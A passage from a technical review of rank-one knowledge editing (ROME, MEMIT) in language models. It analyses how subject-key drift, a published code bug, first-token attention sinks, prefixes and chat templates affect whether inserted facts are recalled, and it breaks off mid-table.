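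A longer v* can compensate for a poor match, but it never makes equivalent prompts easier to tell apart from unrelated ones. In the example with Seattle 4 points ahead, an edit would have to shift the scores by more than 40 points at full strength, instead of 11, to change the answer for a paraphrase with f = 0.1. That edit would also change the answer for an unrelated subject with the same f and the same 4-point lead. Yan and colleagues' two bounds are inversely proportional to the length of v*, so doubling it halves both the similarity that an equivalent prompt needs and the similarity that an unrelated prompt can safely have.

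Yan and colleagues observed that ROME's edited values are much longer than the originals. This is consistent with their argument, but a poor match between keys can't be the cause in ROME, because ROME inserts the whole trial vector after every prefix while optimising v*, which amounts to assuming f = 1 in all of them. Optimising v* to make the new answer nearly certain could explain the extra length without any key drift.

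### How far the assumptions hold

The single attention path is a strong simplification. ROME edits layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, and many later layers can amplify the change, weaken it or pass it through other tokens. The proof also fixes the attention weight on the subject at its maximum of 1, although the edit itself can change that weight. With a smaller weight, the edit would need an even larger v* or a better match.

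Verma and colleagues approximate the change in the logits as f · U J (v* − W k*), without choosing a path. Here J describes how the final hidden state responds to small changes at the edited layer, and U holds the output vectors of all words. The approximation supports the assumption that the logit change is proportional to f, but only for small changes, and edit vectors are often large. In places they also treat J as close to the identity matrix, because residual connections carry states upward with little change. That is doubtful for most prompts, because residual connections stay at one token and the answer usually appears at a later token, which the edit can reach only through attention.

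The other main assumption is lossless insertion, which means that the edit adds the new pair and leaves every stored pair intact. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that real edits aren't lossless. They infer that an edit adds new knowledge without replacing the old, but the ROME formula also subtracts the old value. The edit vector is v* − W k*, so at a fraction f the layer adds f v* and subtracts f W k*. If the unedited output at k′ is close to W k*, the result is half old value and half new at f = 0.5, and all new at f = 1.

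The lemmas also multiply v* by the raw β, which can run into the thousands. For ROME, they should first divide β by k*ᵀC⁻¹k* and use the edit vector in place of v*. In their measurements, Yan and colleagues do normalise the similarities, and rephrasing the subject's name usually lowers them from 1 to below 0.4. Their main argument is that contexts that retrieve little of an edit need a larger edit vector, which puts other facts at greater risk. With these corrections, that argument holds without lossless insertion.

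### When a larger fraction doesn't help

The edit vector must also work with the prompt used to recall the fact. Verma and colleagues tested this by making ROME edits in English at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and measuring f and efficacy in four other languages. They then fine-tuned the model to make a subject's name produce similar MLP states in different languages, and repeated the edits.

| Test language | f before | f after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after |
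| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7 | 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6 | 39.5 |

In German, f quadrupled and efficacy fell by 11 points. In Urdu, nearly half of the edits counted as successes when only about 2% of the edit vector was being applied. Most of those successes probably had little to do with the edit, since the unedited model can already give the new object a higher probability than the old one. Even in English, where f should be close to 1, efficacy was only 50.8%, so the edits were weak to begin with. The fine-tuning also changed more than the keys, and it lowered the model's accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points.

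Verma and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the values. They compared the English edit vector with the one that ROME would have written for the same fact in German. The part of the German vector perpendicular to the English one was 0.91 times as long as the English vector, and fine-tuning reduced this only to 0.86. Changing f only scales the English vector, so it can't supply the perpendicular part. The English vector comes closest to the German one when multiplied by about 0.47, so raising f from 0.21 to 0.86 overshot the best match.

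Two edit vectors can point in different directions and both produce the right answer, because many different values can make a model output "Paris". This mismatch in direction only weakly predicted how much worse an English edit did than one made directly in the test language, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22.

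## When the subject is the first token

When a one-word subject opens the prompt, its key can differ so much from the average key computed over prefixed prompts that the edit has almost no effect. Such cases provide the most tightly controlled evidence on key mismatch, because researchers could make an edit fail and then work again just by changing the text before the subject. They did this in 2024 on already old models, mainly GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, after a bug in ROME's released code had drawn attention to these subjects.

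### Single edits that ruin a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to edit the CounterFact facts one at a time, each in a fresh copy of the model. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. By this measure, 77 edits caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. After the worst edit to GPT-J, its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero, and its accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 75% to 52%, about chance.

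On the two GPT models, most of the damaging facts had a single common word as their subject, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada", at the start of the prompt. ROME caused no collapses on ZsRE, another editing dataset, probably because the ZsRE prompts are questions, which rarely begin with the subject.

These failures have little effect on the usual scores because they occur for fewer than 0.4% of CounterFact facts. Even for a single edit, the specificity test can miss the damage. After an edit changed the maker of Apple's software Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL still passed the test even though its perplexity was 6,275.

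### Two different keys in one formula

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta and colleagues independently traced the collapses to the same bug. The published update uses the prefixed key k* throughout. The released code replaces it in two places with the unprefixed key, k_u:

W_new = W + (v* − W k_u)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k_u).

The published formula divides by the whitened similarity of k* with itself, which is always positive, but the code divides by the similarity of two different vectors, which can be close to zero or negative.

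The bug doesn't change the layer's output on the editing prompt, because multiplying W_new by k_u cancels the fraction and gives exactly v*. It affects all other text, because the detector in the code is 1/f times as strong as the correct one, where f is the recalled fraction that a correct edit would have at k_u. For most subjects f is close to 1 and the error is harmless, but as f approaches zero the change to the weights grows without limit.

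Yang and colleagues compared the denominators for the collapse cases with those for 1,000 other facts. They also built C-ROME, a corrected version of ROME that uses k* everywhere.

| Model | Mean denominator, normal cases | Mean denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before editing | Highest after ROME, collapse cases | Highest after C-ROME, collapse cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
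| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The denominators are means of absolute values and are far below the 6,400 that the earlier formula gives for a typical GPT-2 XL key, probably because the code first rescales C⁻¹k* to length one, which doesn't change the update. The perplexities are less certain, though all the reported figures are high enough to make the model useless after one edit. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues give an average of 19,878 and a maximum of 179,186 for the same GPT-2 XL cases, so 26,085 can't be the true maximum.

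We can use the denominators to estimate f. If the prefixed keys in the collapse cases are ordinary, a correct denominator would have been about 9.60 on GPT-2 XL. Then f is about 0.04/9.60, or 0.4%, and the detector in the code is 240 times too strong. By the earlier estimate, a correct detector typically responds to unrelated text with about 1/80, so this one would respond with about 3. A typical token in any text would then receive three times the full edit, in either direction. This estimate is rough, but it explains why the model loses its general language ability and not just a few neighbouring facts.

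### Why the first token has an unusual key

GPT-2 XL's tokenizer encodes most of these subjects as a single token. In "Minecraft was created by", the last token of the subject is also the first token of the input, so it can attend only to itself. "Space Needle" doesn't have this problem even at the start of a prompt, because "Needle" can attend to "Space".

Yang and colleagues tested whether position explains the unusual keys. The first tokens of normal prompts had the same unusual keys as the collapse cases, and putting random text in front of the collapse prompts made the subjects' keys ordinary. They judged this from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, but they also measured the keys' spread. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, first-token keys lay 0.58 from their common centre on average, compared with 13.9 for later tokens, so at that depth the first token's key depends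 little on which word it is.

A likely reason is that models use the first position for something other than the word's meaning. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries of the hidden state become very large at certain tokens, often thousands of times the median, and stay nearly constant whatever the text. In GPT-2, these massive activations appeared only at the first token. Later tokens attend heavily to such a token, which researchers call an attention sink. When the MLP's normalisation rescales a state like this, the massive activations far outweigh the other entries, so different words should produce similar keys.

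Position embeddings, which encode each token's position, explain only part of the anomaly. When Yang and colleagues gave first-token subjects the embedding of the second position, GPT-2 XL's average perplexity after the edit fell from 19,878 to 1,398, but perplexity still exceeded 1,000 in every case. GPT-J and Llama-2-7B (without its usual start token) did not improve. The change could hardly have affected these two models, because they encode position only in the attention scores, and the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the score.

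In the reverse test, they gave subjects in second position the embedding of the first position, then edited them. Average perplexity rose from 69 to 39,715 on GPT-2 XL and from 33 to 2,105 on Llama-2-7B, while GPT-J was unaffected. The position embedding therefore contributes in some models but can't be the whole cause.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, directly tested the effect of having no earlier tokens to attend to. They forced the sixteenth token of a text to attend only to itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of attention heads that used this token as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%, and its hidden state grew very large, as a first token's does. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, though only weakly in Mistral-7B. They also produced massive activations by repeating one token throughout a text, so that each token could attend to others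 but had nothing different to take from them.

This may explain an exception among the GPT-J collapses, where a few subjects were repeated names such as "Jackson Jackson". The second "Jackson" isn't the first token, but the only earlier token it can attend to is almost identical to it. Kiya and colleagues did not measure ROME's keys or test GPT-J, so this is a conjecture.

### Start tokens and full stops

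Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B survive the edits that ruin the GPT models. Their tokenizers put a beginning-of-sequence token before every input, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed this token and repeated the edits, all three models collapsed too.

Removing the start token also gives a model a kind of input that was rare in its training. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that when a model has always had a start token in training, removing it eliminates the sink and greatly reduces performance. Kiya and colleagues, however, still found a strong sink on the first word in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B when there was no start token, though they found almost none in Mistral-7B. Since Mistral-7B collapsed anyway, a strong sink on the subject doesn't seem to be necessary for the failure.

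The 21 collapse cases on Llama-2-7B occur with the start token in place. Their subjects end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." or "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and ROME reads the key at that full stop. Yang and colleagues did not explain these cases, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest a reason. In Llama-2-7B, massive activations also appear at the first full stop or line break in a text. In the bare prompt, that is the full stop in "Jr.". In the prefixed prompts, each prefix ends with its own full stop, so the one in "Jr." is no longer the first and should have an ordinary key. The two keys would then differ for much the same reason as in the first-token cases.

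The explanation also fits the models that don't collapse on these subjects. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards* that, with a start token present, the first full stop keeps its massive activations in Llama-2-7B but loses them in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, it has none even without a start token. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were stable when Yang and colleagues edited the 21 facts, as was GPT-2 XL, where only the first token has massive activations. Using prefixes without full stops would test the explanation directly. The subject's full stop should then be the first in both kinds of prompt, which should bring the two keys closer together.

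### Comparing the repairs

C-ROME is the same repair as Gupta and colleagues' r-ROME. C-ROME and p-ROME, which uses unprefixed keys, both prevent the blow-up by making the denominator the similarity of a vector with itself.

For single edits, the repairs hardly change the average scores. On GPT-2 XL, the combined score is 89.4 with the original code and 89.2 with r-ROME. Gupta and colleagues report that r-ROME raised generalization on GPT-J from 96.3 to 99.1, but this gain is doubtful because Meng and colleagues had already measured 99.1 with the original method.

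The bug does far more harm when edits accumulate in one model. With 85 dangerous facts among CounterFact's 21,919, a random sequence of 5,000 edits to GPT-J contains about 19 of them, and one is enough to wreck the model for every fact that follows. These are Gupta and colleagues' scores for GPT-J after 5,000 successive edits:

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
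| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

Part of ROME's reputation for failing after many edits therefore comes from the bug. But r-ROME also loses specificity, which is 83.5 in the unedited model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines gradually.

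The averages don't show how p-ROME performs on first-token subjects. It should succeed on the bare prompt, where its key is exact. But if all first tokens have nearly the same key, the first token of any other prompt would also trigger an edit to "Minecraft".

In *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers of EasyEdit, a library of editing methods, to include r-ROME, and they agreed. Published results for "ROME" can come from either the original code or r-ROME, and the difference matters most in experiments with successive edits.

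### Restoring the edit with a prefix

The repaired code no longer breaks the model, but it doesn't make the edits succeed. When Yang and colleagues applied C-ROME to the collapse cases, efficacy on GPT-2 XL was 5.19% (4 edits out of 77), whereas it is usually above 90% in normal cases. They then put one of the random prefixes used during editing in front of the test prompts.

| Model | Test | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
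| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse cases, no prefix | 5.19 | 14.29 | 97.40 |
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse cases, prefix added | 100 | 16.88 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | Normal cases | 96.16 | 41.88 | 97.34 |
| GPT-J | Collapse cases, no prefix | 30.59 | 30.77 | 82.35 |
| GPT-J | Collapse cases, prefix added | 100 | 32.94 | 89.41 |
| GPT-J | Normal cases | 99.77 | 50.00 | 95.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | Collapse cases, no prefix | 18.65 | 12.70 | 100 |
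| Llama-2-7B | Collapse cases, prefix added | 91.27 | 29.37 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | Normal cases | 91.95 | 46.73 | 97.56 |

The two tests use the same editing method and facts, and their prompts differ only in the text before the subject. The new fact was therefore in the weights, but the bare prompt did not retrieve it. This agrees with our estimate from the denominators that a correct edit would add only about 0.4% of the edit vector on the bare prompt. For GPT-J the estimate is 0.3%, so its 31% efficacy without a prefix is surprisingly high. These estimates are means, and the fraction may be much larger for some subjects.

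Besides changing the key, the prefix gives later tokens something else to attend to and moves the attention sink off the subject. Fully isolating the key's effect would require keeping the bare prompt and replacing only the vector that enters the edited matrix. The prefixes are also the most favourable possible, because ROME had already used them to compute both k* and v*. Success with them doesn't guarantee success after different text of the same length.

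The low generalization scores must have another cause, because in paraphrases that open with an unrelated sentence, the subject is already away from the first position and a prefix can repair little. On GPT-2 XL, the paraphrases even scored higher than the editing prompt before the prefix was added. Generalization is also modest in the normal cases, at 42% on GPT-2 XL, whereas Gupta and colleagues report 95.8% for the same repair. Yang and colleagues probably used the stricter test, in which the new answer must rank first. Even so, the collapse cases do worse than the normal ones. Words such as "Canada" or "Revolution" occur in many different contexts, and the representation of a single token may depend more on the surrounding text than that of a long, distinctive name, but the experiment doesn't test this.

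The same failure can occur in any model whose key shifts far enough, since the recalled fraction depends only on the keys, not on why they differ. But a start token removes the most extreme source of mismatch. We therefore can't infer from the loss of more than 99% on GPT-2 XL how much an edit loses in Llama-3 when a question or a long article precedes the subject. Some newer models also lack a start token. Qwen2-7B's tokenizer doesn't add one, and Kiya and colleagues found that 82% of the model's attention heads use the first token as a sink, whatever that token is. A plain prompt that opens with a one-token subject could therefore cause the same mismatch in Qwen2-7B.

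## Measured drift under rephrasing, long text and depth

When other text precedes the subject in both cases, its key usually shifts only part of the way. Yan and colleagues measured the shift in Llama-2-7B, where a start token keeps the subject out of first position. They took 100 CounterFact facts and compared each subject's key in layer 5 before and after three changes:

- Rephrased subject. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten alternative names for each subject, in the way that "Republic of Slovenia" is an alternative to "Slovenia".
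- Shuffled subject. They put the tokens of the name in ten random orders.
- Long text. They added a random span of 512 tokens from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They call this text "appended", but it must have come before the name to change the key.

Each value is the whitened similarity between the new key and the original, normalised so that it equals f, the fraction of an edit stored under the original key that is recalled with the new one.

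Rephrasing and shuffling generally lowered the value from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Long text lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

Yan and colleagues then made single edits to 400 other facts per dataset and counted how often the model ranked the new object first.

| Model and dataset | Editor | Editing prompt | Rephrased subject | Shuffled subject | Long text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
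| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 99.9 | 71.1 | 14.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 99.6 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 94.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, ZsRE | ROME | 92.1 | 44.4 | 4.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, ZsRE | ROME | 98.3 | 53.8 | 11.0 | 76.8 |

The last three columns cover half of the altered prompts. On the other half, ROME's CounterFact scores on Llama-2-7B differ by less than two points.

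### Why long text costs so few edits

On Llama-2-7B, long text removes between 10% and 80% of the edit vector, but ROME loses only about ten points of success. The margin between the two answers can explain why the loss is so small. In the earlier example, Paris overtakes Seattle once f exceeds 0.36, so an edit that loses half its strength still works. If the measured fractions were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9, the average edit would keep 55% of its strength, and if 10% of edits failed, the threshold would be about 0.27. Real facts have different thresholds, but the calculation shows how a large drift in the keys can have a small effect on the score.

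The measured fractions may also understate how much of the edit survives. Yan and colleagues seem to have used the key from the unaltered prompt as their reference, but ROME stores the edit under an average of keys from prefixed prompts. That average should be closer to the key after a long text than the unaltered prompt's key is.

Yan and colleagues plot the keys for "Slovenia" in two dimensions and describe the effect of long text as a slight shift. f could still drop a lot, because the plot keeps only the directions in which the plotted keys vary most, and these may not be the directions that determine f.

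Long text does more harm on ZsRE, where ROME loses 24 points on Llama-2-7B and about 21 on Qwen2-7B. Yan and colleagues measured keys only on CounterFact, so the larger loss could come from greater key drift or from thinner margins. On Llama-2-7B, ROME already fails on 8% of the ZsRE editing prompts, which suggests its margins there are thinner.

The 61% success rate for rephrased subjects is surprisingly high if most of the fractions are below 0.4. An unfamiliar name may also weaken the model's recall of the old fact, so that a smaller part of the edit is enough to override it. Another possible explanation is that some measurements compare two rephrasings with each other instead of comparing one with the original name. An appendix describes comparing the rephrasings' keys in pairs, and two rephrasings can differ more from each other than either does from the original.

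### Paraphrases that leave the key alone

Rewording the prompt while keeping the subject's name hurts ROME almost as much as changing the name. Its success was 63.8% on reworded prompts, compared with 61.0% on rephrased subjects. But rewording can change the key only if it changes the text before the name.

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that in GPT-J, the cosine similarity between the keys for two facts about the same subject was close to 1. This is expected, since the relation comes after the subject's name in most editing prompts.

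ROME loses 36 points on paraphrases but only ten when 512 tokens of unrelated text come before the name, so key drift probably causes less than half of the paraphrase loss. The rest may come from the value vector, which ROME optimised for one wording, or from the changed words after the name. This is uncertain because a few words that state the relation before the name could move the key further than a long unrelated passage does.

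### Why shuffling isn't a test of position

Yan and colleagues shuffled subjects to show how the key changes when a token changes position. But shuffling "Sloven" and "ia" also changes which token comes last, so the editor's key comes from "ia" and the test key from "Sloven". The shuffled tokens also no longer spell the country's name, so the model is less likely to retrieve anything about Slovenia.

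Moving a subject to a later position in a document leaves the name and its last token unchanged, and that token can still attend to the rest of the name at the same distance. We can therefore infer almost nothing about subjects that appear late in a text from ROME's 13% success rate on shuffled subjects. That rate also isn't clearly a failure of the edit, since a user who types "iaSloven" may not mean Slovenia.

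The 13% may even be an overestimate of success on scrambled names, because randomly shuffling a two-token name leaves it unchanged half the time unless the experimenter excludes the original order.

### Unrelated passages with similar keys

Text about something else can also trigger an edit. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikitext-103 for the keys most similar to those of CounterFact subjects, excluding passages that contained the subject's tokens. For "Michael Jordan", the closest match was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe". For "Emmitt Smith", an American football player, it was a list of baseball pitchers, and for "BMW Z3", it was a rally report ending in "The Toyota Celica".

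These similarities aren't normalised, but we can estimate the fraction of an edit recalled by dividing each one by the average similarity of a key with itself. In Llama-2-7B this average is 11,008, the number of entries in a key. The passage about Kobe, at 3,898.8, would recall about 35% of an edit to Michael Jordan, and the list of pitchers, at 8,469.9, would recall about 77% of an edit to Emmitt Smith. The true fractions may be lower, because names are rarer than ordinary words and their keys may have above-average similarity with themselves.

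These are the closest matches in a very large sample, so they don't show that such leaks are common. ROME left 96.1% of the related facts in the standard test intact on Llama-2-7B. Yan and colleagues also inferred the leak from the keys and did not report whether editing a fact about Michael Jordan changes the model's answers about Kobe Bryant.

Still, the overlap limits how much widening the match can help, because strengthening the edit for a rephrased name would also strengthen it for the passage about Kobe. To separate the two, an editor has to change the keys, as Yan and colleagues do with a trained adapter.

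*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu et al.) reports a similar pattern in newer models. In two layers of Qwen2.5-14B, the cosine between keys of different subjects averaged close to zero over 200 pairs. But for closely related names such as "iPhone 16" and "iPhone 11", it was about 0.5, measured in Qwen2.5-7B. Editing the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 also changed its answer for the iPhone 11.

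Liu and colleagues' editor, RoSE, leaves out the covariance matrix. Without that matrix, f is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the keys' lengths, so roughly half of the edit would reach the iPhone 11. They report that the problem is no worse in RoSE than in the leading editors that keep the matrix.

### Drift and the depth of the edited layer

Two keys for the same subject can also have a cosine of 0.5. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared subject keys from the editing prompt with those from a rephrased version, using GPT-J and 500 items from MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that chain several facts together. The average cosine fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

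Some decline is expected because each layer's attention can bring more of the preceding text into the subject's state, so differences between two prompts can accumulate across layers.

The edits also generalized less well at deeper layers. The MQuAKE columns below give accuracy on a rephrased question about the edited fact, split by whether that fact is the first or second step of the chain. The other columns are based on 100 facts from CounterFact.

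| Edited layer | MQuAKE, first step | MQuAKE, second step | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact efficacy | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 620.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 72.1 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 617.9 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 | 602.1 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 73.0 | 94.0 | 543.2 |

He and colleagues conclude that the growing difference between keys partly causes the loss of generalization. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across layers, and many other things also change with depth.

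Deep edits perform worse even when the keys should match well. Efficacy is measured on the editing prompt itself, yet it falls from 100% to 94%. Fluency, which drops when the model's text becomes repetitive, also falls sharply. An edit at layer 20 seems to disturb the model in ways that have little to do with rephrasing.

An edit to the subject's state may also come too late to affect the answer. GPT-J has 28 layers, and by layer 20 the last token of the prompt may already have received most of the subject information it uses. He et al. found signs of this in questions that need two facts, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" When they edited the first fact (which building is tallest), accuracy on the whole question fell from 28.3% at layer 5 to 3.3% at layer 20. When they edited the second (where that building is), accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.0%, even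 though the later edit generalized less well to simple rephrasings. Key drift alone wouldn't produce this rise, but it makes sense if the model looks up the second fact in later layers.

The value vector is another possible cause. With few layers left above the edit, the optimiser may find a v* that produces the answer for one wording but not for others.

The comparison of keys also has weaknesses. He and colleagues used raw cosines, which are a poor guide to f. Their average may also combine two very different groups of pairs. If a rephrasing leaves the text before the name unchanged, the cosine is exactly 1 at every layer, so if the average includes such pairs, the cosines of the others must average less than the reported figure. In the accuracy tests, eight sample questions and answers came before the real question, which could shift the key further than rephrasing alone.

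Replacing only the rephrased prompt's key with k* would help separate these explanations. If drift is the main cause, generalization at layer 20 should return to nearly its layer-5 level.

### Content, length and position

Adding text before a subject changes what the subject can attend to, the amount of text, and the subject's distance from the start. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) changed the content of the preceding text and kept the rest of the sentence fixed. For example, it replaced "In the news article," with "During the committee meeting," before the same name, which leaves the name's position almost or exactly unchanged.

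Averaged over 1,000 sets of sentences, the squared distance between keys was about 3.2 when the opening words changed and 22.6 when the name changed. The length-adjusted figures imply a cosine of roughly 0.9 between keys for the same name after different openings, and roughly 0.25 between keys for different names after the same opening. A short neutral phrase therefore moves the key much less than a change of subject. But these distances aren't whitened, so we can't convert them into recalled fractions.

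Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, come closest to testing length on its own. They used MEMIT to insert 200 CounterFact facts at once, then put prefixes of different lengths before the test prompts. An edit counted as successful only if the model's top answer was the new object.

| Model | No prefix | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.5 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
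| DeepSeek-7B | 99.5 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

Llama-2-7B lost 21 points with a 50-token prefix, 14 of them from the first five tokens. In a separate test, lengthening the prefix from 5 to 200 tokens lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 66.5% on Llama-2-7B and from 94.2% to 82.3% on DeepSeek-7B. Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points.

A five-token prefix thus did more harm to batch-edited facts than a 512-token prefix did in Yan and colleagues' single-fact test, where MEMIT lost 7 points on Llama-2-7B. Batch size has little effect on how far a prefix moves a subject's key, so the difference is more likely because 200 simultaneous edits interfere with one another and leave each with a smaller margin. However, the two experiments also used different prefixes.

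Dai and colleagues blame embedding misalignment, their term for facts with similar keys needing dissimilar edit vectors. With a five-token prefix on Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 46% for the ten most misaligned facts and 94% for the ten least misaligned. Without a prefix, only three of the 200 edits failed, so at least seven of the ten most misaligned facts had been edited successfully. Misalignment therefore seems to make an edit easier for a prefix to disrupt. The prefix could do this by shifting the key, but Dai and colleagues did not measure the keys after adding prefixes.

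The content of added text can matter more than its length. In their work on context-robust editing, Park and colleagues tested edited models with prefixes built around particular words. On Llama-3, success fell by 38.2% when the prefix contained the old object and by 6.1% when it contained the subject, but rose by 3.3% when it contained the new object. On Mistral, success fell in all three cases, by 40.4%, 13.3% and 5.9% respectively. The large losses have a more obvious explanation than key drift. If the prefix mentions the old object, such as Seattle, the model is more likely to answer "Seattle" however well the edit's key matches.

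Related text can do this without naming the old answer. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Is it possible to edit large language models robustly?*) tested prompts preceded by the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the original answer removed. On Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME's success fell from 99.9% to 55.7% and MEMIT's from 99.9% to 81.2%. The original answer reappeared in 26.3% of the ROME-edited model's outputs.

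Ma and colleagues then lengthened the text by adding the profile of another, randomly chosen subject at the front. ROME's success fell only to 51.7% and MEMIT's to 79.9%. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the extra profile raised ROME's success from 53.9% to 58.7%. So most of the loss came with the related profile rather than the added length. A profile can shift the subject's key, but it can also cue facts that point to the old answer. Ma and colleagues measured only the outputs, so their results can't separate these two effects.

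In another of their tests, the question after the profile referred to the subject by a pronoun, and ROME's success on the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 21.3%. The name appeared only in the profile, so the question contained no subject key for the edit to match.

*DocMEdit* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether edited models can update the introductions of Wikipedia articles with an average of 2.78 new facts each. MEMIT raised Llama-2's score for including the right entities from 0.5 to only 2.5, while a method that retrieves the facts and puts them in the prompt reached 23.9. The task requires a model to combine several edits and write a long text, so it could fail even if every key matched.

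None of these experiments isolates position. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-J use rotary position encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between tokens and not on their absolute positions. Shifting an entire input by 500 positions would therefore leave the key unchanged. The distance from the subject to earlier tokens could matter, however, especially the distance to the start token, which receives much of the attention. Adding real text changes both this distance and the content. Researchers could change the distance alone by skipping position numbers between the start token and the subject. Yang and colleagues did manipulate position directly by swapping position embeddings, but only for subjects at the start of the input.

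The evidence also comes from older models. The newest models these researchers edited are from the Qwen2.5 series, released in 2024. The measurements of subject keys in that series compare different subjects rather than the same subject in different contexts.

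## Questions, instructions and chat templates

Most people use a language model by asking it questions or giving it instructions. Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers and role labels that separate the user's text from the model's. ROME and MEMIT estimate the subject key from plain sentences, so when a user asks an edited chat model about the Space Needle, the model computes the key after text that the estimate didn't cover. The available measurements suggest that this weakens a single edit only slightly, but no published experiment seems to have directly measured how a template affects ROME or MEMIT keys.

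### What a template puts before the subject

With the markers described in words, a short question reaches a Llama-3 chat model in this form:

*(start of text) (user's turn opens) Which city is the Space Needle in? (turn ends) (model's turn opens)*

Everything before "Needle" can affect the key, including the opening markers and the word "user" that Llama-3 places between them. The markers after the question can't affect the key, but they can affect the answer, because the model has to start its reply from a marker several tokens after the name. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it only has to finish the sentence.

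Real prompts often contain more than a question. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues wrote test queries that open with a system message telling the model to answer without explaining. The user's turn then asks for a short answer before giving the question, so nearly forty words and several markers come first.

The estimation prefixes are short pieces of ordinary prose and contain nothing like this. Newer editors have kept the same approach. The SUIT editor of Park and colleagues averages keys over various prefixes, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu and colleagues, November 2026) uses a plain completion, "The president of the United States is", as its example of an editing prompt.

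In a model without a start token, such as Qwen2-7B, a chat template can help because its markers move a one-word subject out of first position, much as an added prefix did in GPT-2 XL. But half of MEMIT's key estimate would still come from the bare prompt, where the subject comes first.

### From statements to instructions

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* is about models that have received several new facts about the same subject, which is a hard case for MEMIT. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) explain in *MEMIT-Merge* that "John Smith now plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" give the same key, and one key can't produce two different outputs. When they inserted 100 facts about John Smith into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT succeeded on 31% of them, compared with 99% when every fact had its own subject. Their editor, also called MEMIT-Merge, optimises one value vector for all the facts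 about a subject and succeeded on 67%.

Liu and colleagues made joint edits of this kind with plain statements and tested the model with instructed queries in its chat template. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge scored 99.2 on the original statements and 75.5 on the instructed queries. The unedited model scored 26.0 on the same queries, so most of the edit's effect carried over to the new format.

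On paraphrases, MEMIT-Merge scored 55.6 with plain statements and 52.8 with instructions. Rewording caused most of the drop, and the change of format lowered the score by only about 3 more points. The score had little room to fall, though, because the unedited model scored 38.7 on the instructed paraphrases.

To explain the failures, Liu and colleagues compare two lengths. The deviation is how much the edit's contribution to the layer's output changes when the prompt changes form. The tolerance is how much random noise can be added to v* before the new answer becomes unreliable. They predict that an edit will fail when the deviation exceeds the tolerance.

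| Measurement | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
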